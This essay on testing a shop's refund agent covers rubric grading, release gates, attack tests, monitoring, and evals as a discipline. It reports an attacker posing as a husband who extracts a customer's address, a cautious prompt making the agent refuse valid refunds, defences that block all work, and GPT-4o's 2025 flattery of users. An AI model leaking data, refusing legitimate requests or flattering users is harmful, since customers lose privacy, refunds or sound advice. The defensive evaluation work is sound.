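Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test for a refund agent that combines several kinds of check. A model grades whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. Programs check that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100.

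Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the tester didn't anticipate. But *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that many failures are visible only in the steps. The shop can address both concerns by forbidding particular steps, such as opening another customer's order, and letting the agent choose the rest.

Its whole suite could look like this. The requirements, and all results for the assistant below, are invented.

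| Check | What decides | Cases and runs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund amount | Equality test | 12 orders, no model | All correct |
| Tool-call format | Program | Every run below | All valid |
| End state | Program compares payouts with the policy | Every run below | No forbidden payout |
| Rubric | Model grader, pass mark 0.9 | 200 cases, 5 runs each | At least 85% of runs pass |
| False promises | Model grader, then staff | 2,000 past questions, 1 run each | At most 12 |
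| Refused refunds | Program checks for the payout | 500 valid requests, 1 run each | At most 16 |
| Attack | Program and staff | 40 scenarios, each with up to 200 emails and $50 | No scenario broken |

The limit of 12 false promises was calculated earlier for a tolerance of 1%, and 16 refusals in 500 correspond to a tolerance of 5%. The attack test uses the attacker from the previous section's threat model. Because the refund tool's code already blocks payments on old orders, in most scenarios the attacker wants something else, such as another customer's address or a written promise of money.

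The shop runs two candidate versions through the suite:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checks | all pass | all pass |
| Average rubric score | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Runs that reach the pass mark | 95% | 90% |
| False promises | 7 of 2,000 | 5 of 2,000 |
| Refused refunds | 6 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Attack scenarios broken | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Decision | reject | release |

Version 1 writes better replies than version 2 and refuses fewer valid refunds. But in two scenarios, an attacker posing as a customer's husband persuaded it to reveal her address. The shop won't release a version that fails the attack requirement, however well it does on the other checks, so it rejects version 1 and releases version 2. Version 2 withstood the attacks in all 40 scenarios, but its true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be about 7%.

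### Why an average gives the wrong answer

Suppose a manager asks for one number, so the shop converts the last four checks to percentages (rubric score, runs without a false promise, valid refunds paid, attacks withstood) and averages them. Version 1 gets 97.4 and version 2 gets 97.0, so version 1 ranks higher even though it gives away addresses.

Like the points in a rubric, the four percentages can offset one another, so 2.5 extra points of rubric score make up for one successful attack. Unequal weights would change the number of points needed, but the scores could still offset one another. The attack percentage also depends on which scenarios the tester chose. If the shop adds 60 easy scenarios that version 1 withstands, that version's attack score rises from 95% to 98%, although the same two attacks still work.

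A single number would be easier to defend if it converted everything to money. This works fairly well for false promises, because the shop knows how many questions it receives. At 2,000 questions a month and $80 per false promise, version 1 would cost about $560 a month and version 2 about $400. For attacks, the shop would have to guess how many people will try, and that number may jump as soon as somebody posts a working attack online.

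*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) also adds up results of this kind, scoring defences by usefulness under attack plus 100 minus the attack success rate. On simulated banking tasks, its own system scores 130.55 and a rival 123.61. Its system completed more of the users' tasks under attack (36% against 25%), but attacks on it succeeded four times as often (5.56% against 1.39%). A bank might well prefer the rival for its lower attack success rate, which the sum alone doesn't show.

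The release gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* compares each score with its own threshold instead of adding the scores together. It tests a marketing assistant on task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety and citation of evidence. The gate promotes a version only if all five results meet their thresholds, rejects it if any result falls below 70% of its threshold, and otherwise holds it for a person to examine. The first two of 38 test runs scored 100% on task success, 100% on memory and 97% on safety, but 50% on evidence. The gate rejected both versions, even though these four scores average 87%.

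The gate in the same study has a 95% threshold for its safety checks, which include prompt injections, so a version can go ahead when one attack in 20 works. Of the 36 runs that the gate promoted, 34 had a safety score below 100%. That may be acceptable for an internal marketing tool, but the shop's gate would have stopped any version that an attacker had broken.

Bhardwaj also gives the release gate three outcomes. If the results are inconclusive, or the suite has covered too little of the agent's behaviour, the decision goes to a person instead of the gate blocking the release automatically. That person needs real authority to hold the release.

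### When caution costs customers their refunds

The developers try to fix version 1 by adding a line to its prompt that tells it not to act if anything about a request seems unusual. It now withstands all 40 attack scenarios but refuses 45 of the 500 valid refunds. Honest customers also send unusual requests, such as asking for a refund on a gift that somebody else ordered. The edited version now fails a different requirement, which the shop would have missed if it had rerun only the attack test.

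Many defences discard too much, such as a whole email because it contains one hidden instruction. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested a defence that chooses the permitted tools at the start of a task. On the paper's open-ended tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed none of the work. In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), several systems avoided the attacker's action in 94–100% of 252 scenarios, but properly handled the suspicious text as data in only 31.7–72.6%. A customer who quotes a courier's instructions in a complaint needs the assistant to read them without obeying them.

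More selective defences interfere much less with ordinary tasks. *RAISED* (2026) trained one model to resist injections, which cut the attack success rate on a standard benchmark from 39.5% to 1.0% while the model stayed useful on ordinary tasks. *PIPETTE* (2026) has the model inspect incoming text, ignore the injected part and use the rest. One model completed 92.8% of its normal tasks with this defence and 93.8% without it. Against one adaptive attack, however, its completion rate for user tasks fell from 97.5% to 87.5%. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a defence that reviews risky tool calls blocked only one of 899 calls during ordinary work.

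Security and usefulness often conflict, but how much depends on the defence. Before making the assistant more cautious, the shop should look for more limits like the refund tool's age check, which does not inconvenience honest customers.

### Which checks to run first

A single failed gate is enough to reject a version, so the shop can save money by choosing the order in which it runs the checks. The equality tests take seconds and cost almost nothing. At 20 cents per graded run, the rubric test costs $200, the false-promise test $400 plus staff time, and the refused-refund test at most $100. The attack test can cost up to $2,000.

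If two checks fail independently, the cheaper plan is to start with the one that has the lower value of:

cost of the check ÷ chance that it rejects the version

Suppose the rubric test rejects 20% of new versions and the attack test rejects 40%. Dividing each test's cost by its rejection rate gives $200 ÷ 0.2 = $1,000 for the rubric test and $2,000 ÷ 0.4 = $5,000 for the attack test, so the rubric test should run first. The shop then spends $200 + 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,800 on average. In the opposite order, it would spend $2,000 + 0.6 × $200 = $2,120.

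The shop can also start the attack test by replaying texts that broke earlier versions. If one still works, the shop can reject the new version without testing it against an adaptive attacker. If they all fail, the shop still needs to run the full test.

Developers can run the equality tests after every code change and a small graded set after every prompt change. They can save the large samples and attacks for versions they might release. Chrome for Developers adds a human evaluation at the end as an acceptance test. A small team can begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Anthropic considers this a good start because early changes tend to have large effects that a small sample can detect.

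If the suite stops at the first failure, developers learn that version 1 failed the attack test but not what else is wrong with it. Before a major repair, it may be worth running the remaining checks anyway.

### What monitoring adds after release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable and began restoring the old version on Monday.

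Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated results and user trials over its testers. This seems right, since nobody else in the process had noticed the fault. The company has since decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when nobody can measure them precisely.

Even a broad suite and careful testers can miss faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two in its coding assistant in spring 2026. One was a line in the system prompt that asked for shorter replies. Several weeks of testing showed no harm, but after the release, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line. The other was a bug in ordinary code. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it kept deleting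 reasoning every turn. The change passed unit and end-to-end tests, yet it made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. A suite that starts every run in a fresh session is unlikely to reveal a bug that appears only after an hour's pause.

Gradual release limits the damage from such faults. If the shop gives a new version to 5% of its customers, it answers about 100 of the month's 2,000 questions. A new mistake that affects 2% of questions has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in those 100, and it reaches about two customers instead of 40. Somebody still has to notice the mistake, which is harder than in a test because live questions don't come with known answers.

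After release, a program can continue the equality test by comparing every real payout with `refund_amount`. A model can grade a sample of replies, and staff can read some of them. Customers report problems that nobody thought of, but few people complain, and mostly about severe faults. Monitoring also covers changes that no release test could have caught, such as a provider's silent update or a new kind of attack.

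All of this evidence comes after the assistant has answered a customer. The shop therefore needs a quick way to restore the old version and should decide beforehand which actions a person must approve. Each confirmed failure can become a new case in the suite.

### A new discipline or an extension of older practice

Some engineers regard evaluating AI as a different activity from testing. Panayotov (2026) writes in *Evals are not tests*, "A test verifies an obligation. An evaluation estimates a tendency." Similarly, *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a test as a repeatable assertion about one case that costs almost nothing, and an evaluation as a process that produces a score from many cases and requires judgement. The distinction is useful because a team that treats one good reply as proof will release an unreliable assistant, while one that accepts a 99% score for `refund_amount` will leave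 a bug in code that should always be right.

Others see testing AI outputs as familiar work. *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, on hamel.dev, argues that most of a data scientist's job has always been setting up experiments, debugging systems that behave randomly and designing good measures. *AIssert*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, gives the software developers' view that "AI software is still software" and should get the usual tests.

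People also tested for tendencies long before language models. Engineers check whether a website answers 95% of requests within two seconds, and factories accept or reject whole batches of goods after inspecting a sample. Dobslaw and colleagues cite a 1948 paper by Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz on the same sequential test that Bhardwaj uses for agents. Once the shop allows at most 12 false promises in 2,000 runs, the assistant's tendency becomes an obligation that it either meets or doesn't.

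Most of the shop's suite has a predecessor, but each predecessor leaves something out:

| Part of the work | Older practice | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for failures | Inspection of samples, sequential tests | Agreed tolerances for AI systems |
| Rubric | Exam marking, acceptance tests by customers | Model graders whose error rates stay the same when the system changes |
| Rewording questions | Property-based and metamorphic testing | Relations that always hold in ordinary language |
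| Attacks | Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and fuzzing, which feeds a program random or malformed input | A dependable way for a model to separate instructions from information |
| Failing tools | Fault injection, which causes errors on purpose | A common list of faults for the whole agent |
| Checking an agent's steps | Logs and assertions | Standard tools that turn recorded steps into automatic tests |
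| Deciding when to stop | Coverage of the program's code | Any accepted measure for agents |

The case for extension is stronger for methods. The mathematics is old, and a tester who ignored it would have to rediscover it. Even *Reality Check* (2025), which calls for a new system of evaluation to study AI's effects on people and organisations, bases its proposal on metrology, the established science of measurement.

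The case for a new discipline depends on the right-hand column and on how unsettled the field is. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation but left out agent testing because that field had only recently begun to develop its own practices. According to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, directors from an international network on AI measurement were still discussing what makes a good evaluation when they met in December 2025.

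Ma and colleagues reject both positions in their simple form. They describe software engineers and AI researchers as having worked mostly separately. Software engineers look for functional faults, AI researchers look for weaknesses in the model, and neither group's methods cover a whole application. This supports combining the two groups' skills more than it supports starting again.

Older testing practice helps least with deciding when to stop. A coverage tool can show that the 12 refund cases ran every line of the refund tool. Ma and colleagues suggest an equivalent for prompts, which groups them by embedding and checks that the tests include every group. But embeddings may put "within 30 days" and "after 30 days" in the same group, and a test of either would then count as covering both. The shop can report how many questions it asked and how many attacks it tried, but nobody can yet say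 what share of the assistant's possible behaviour they covered.
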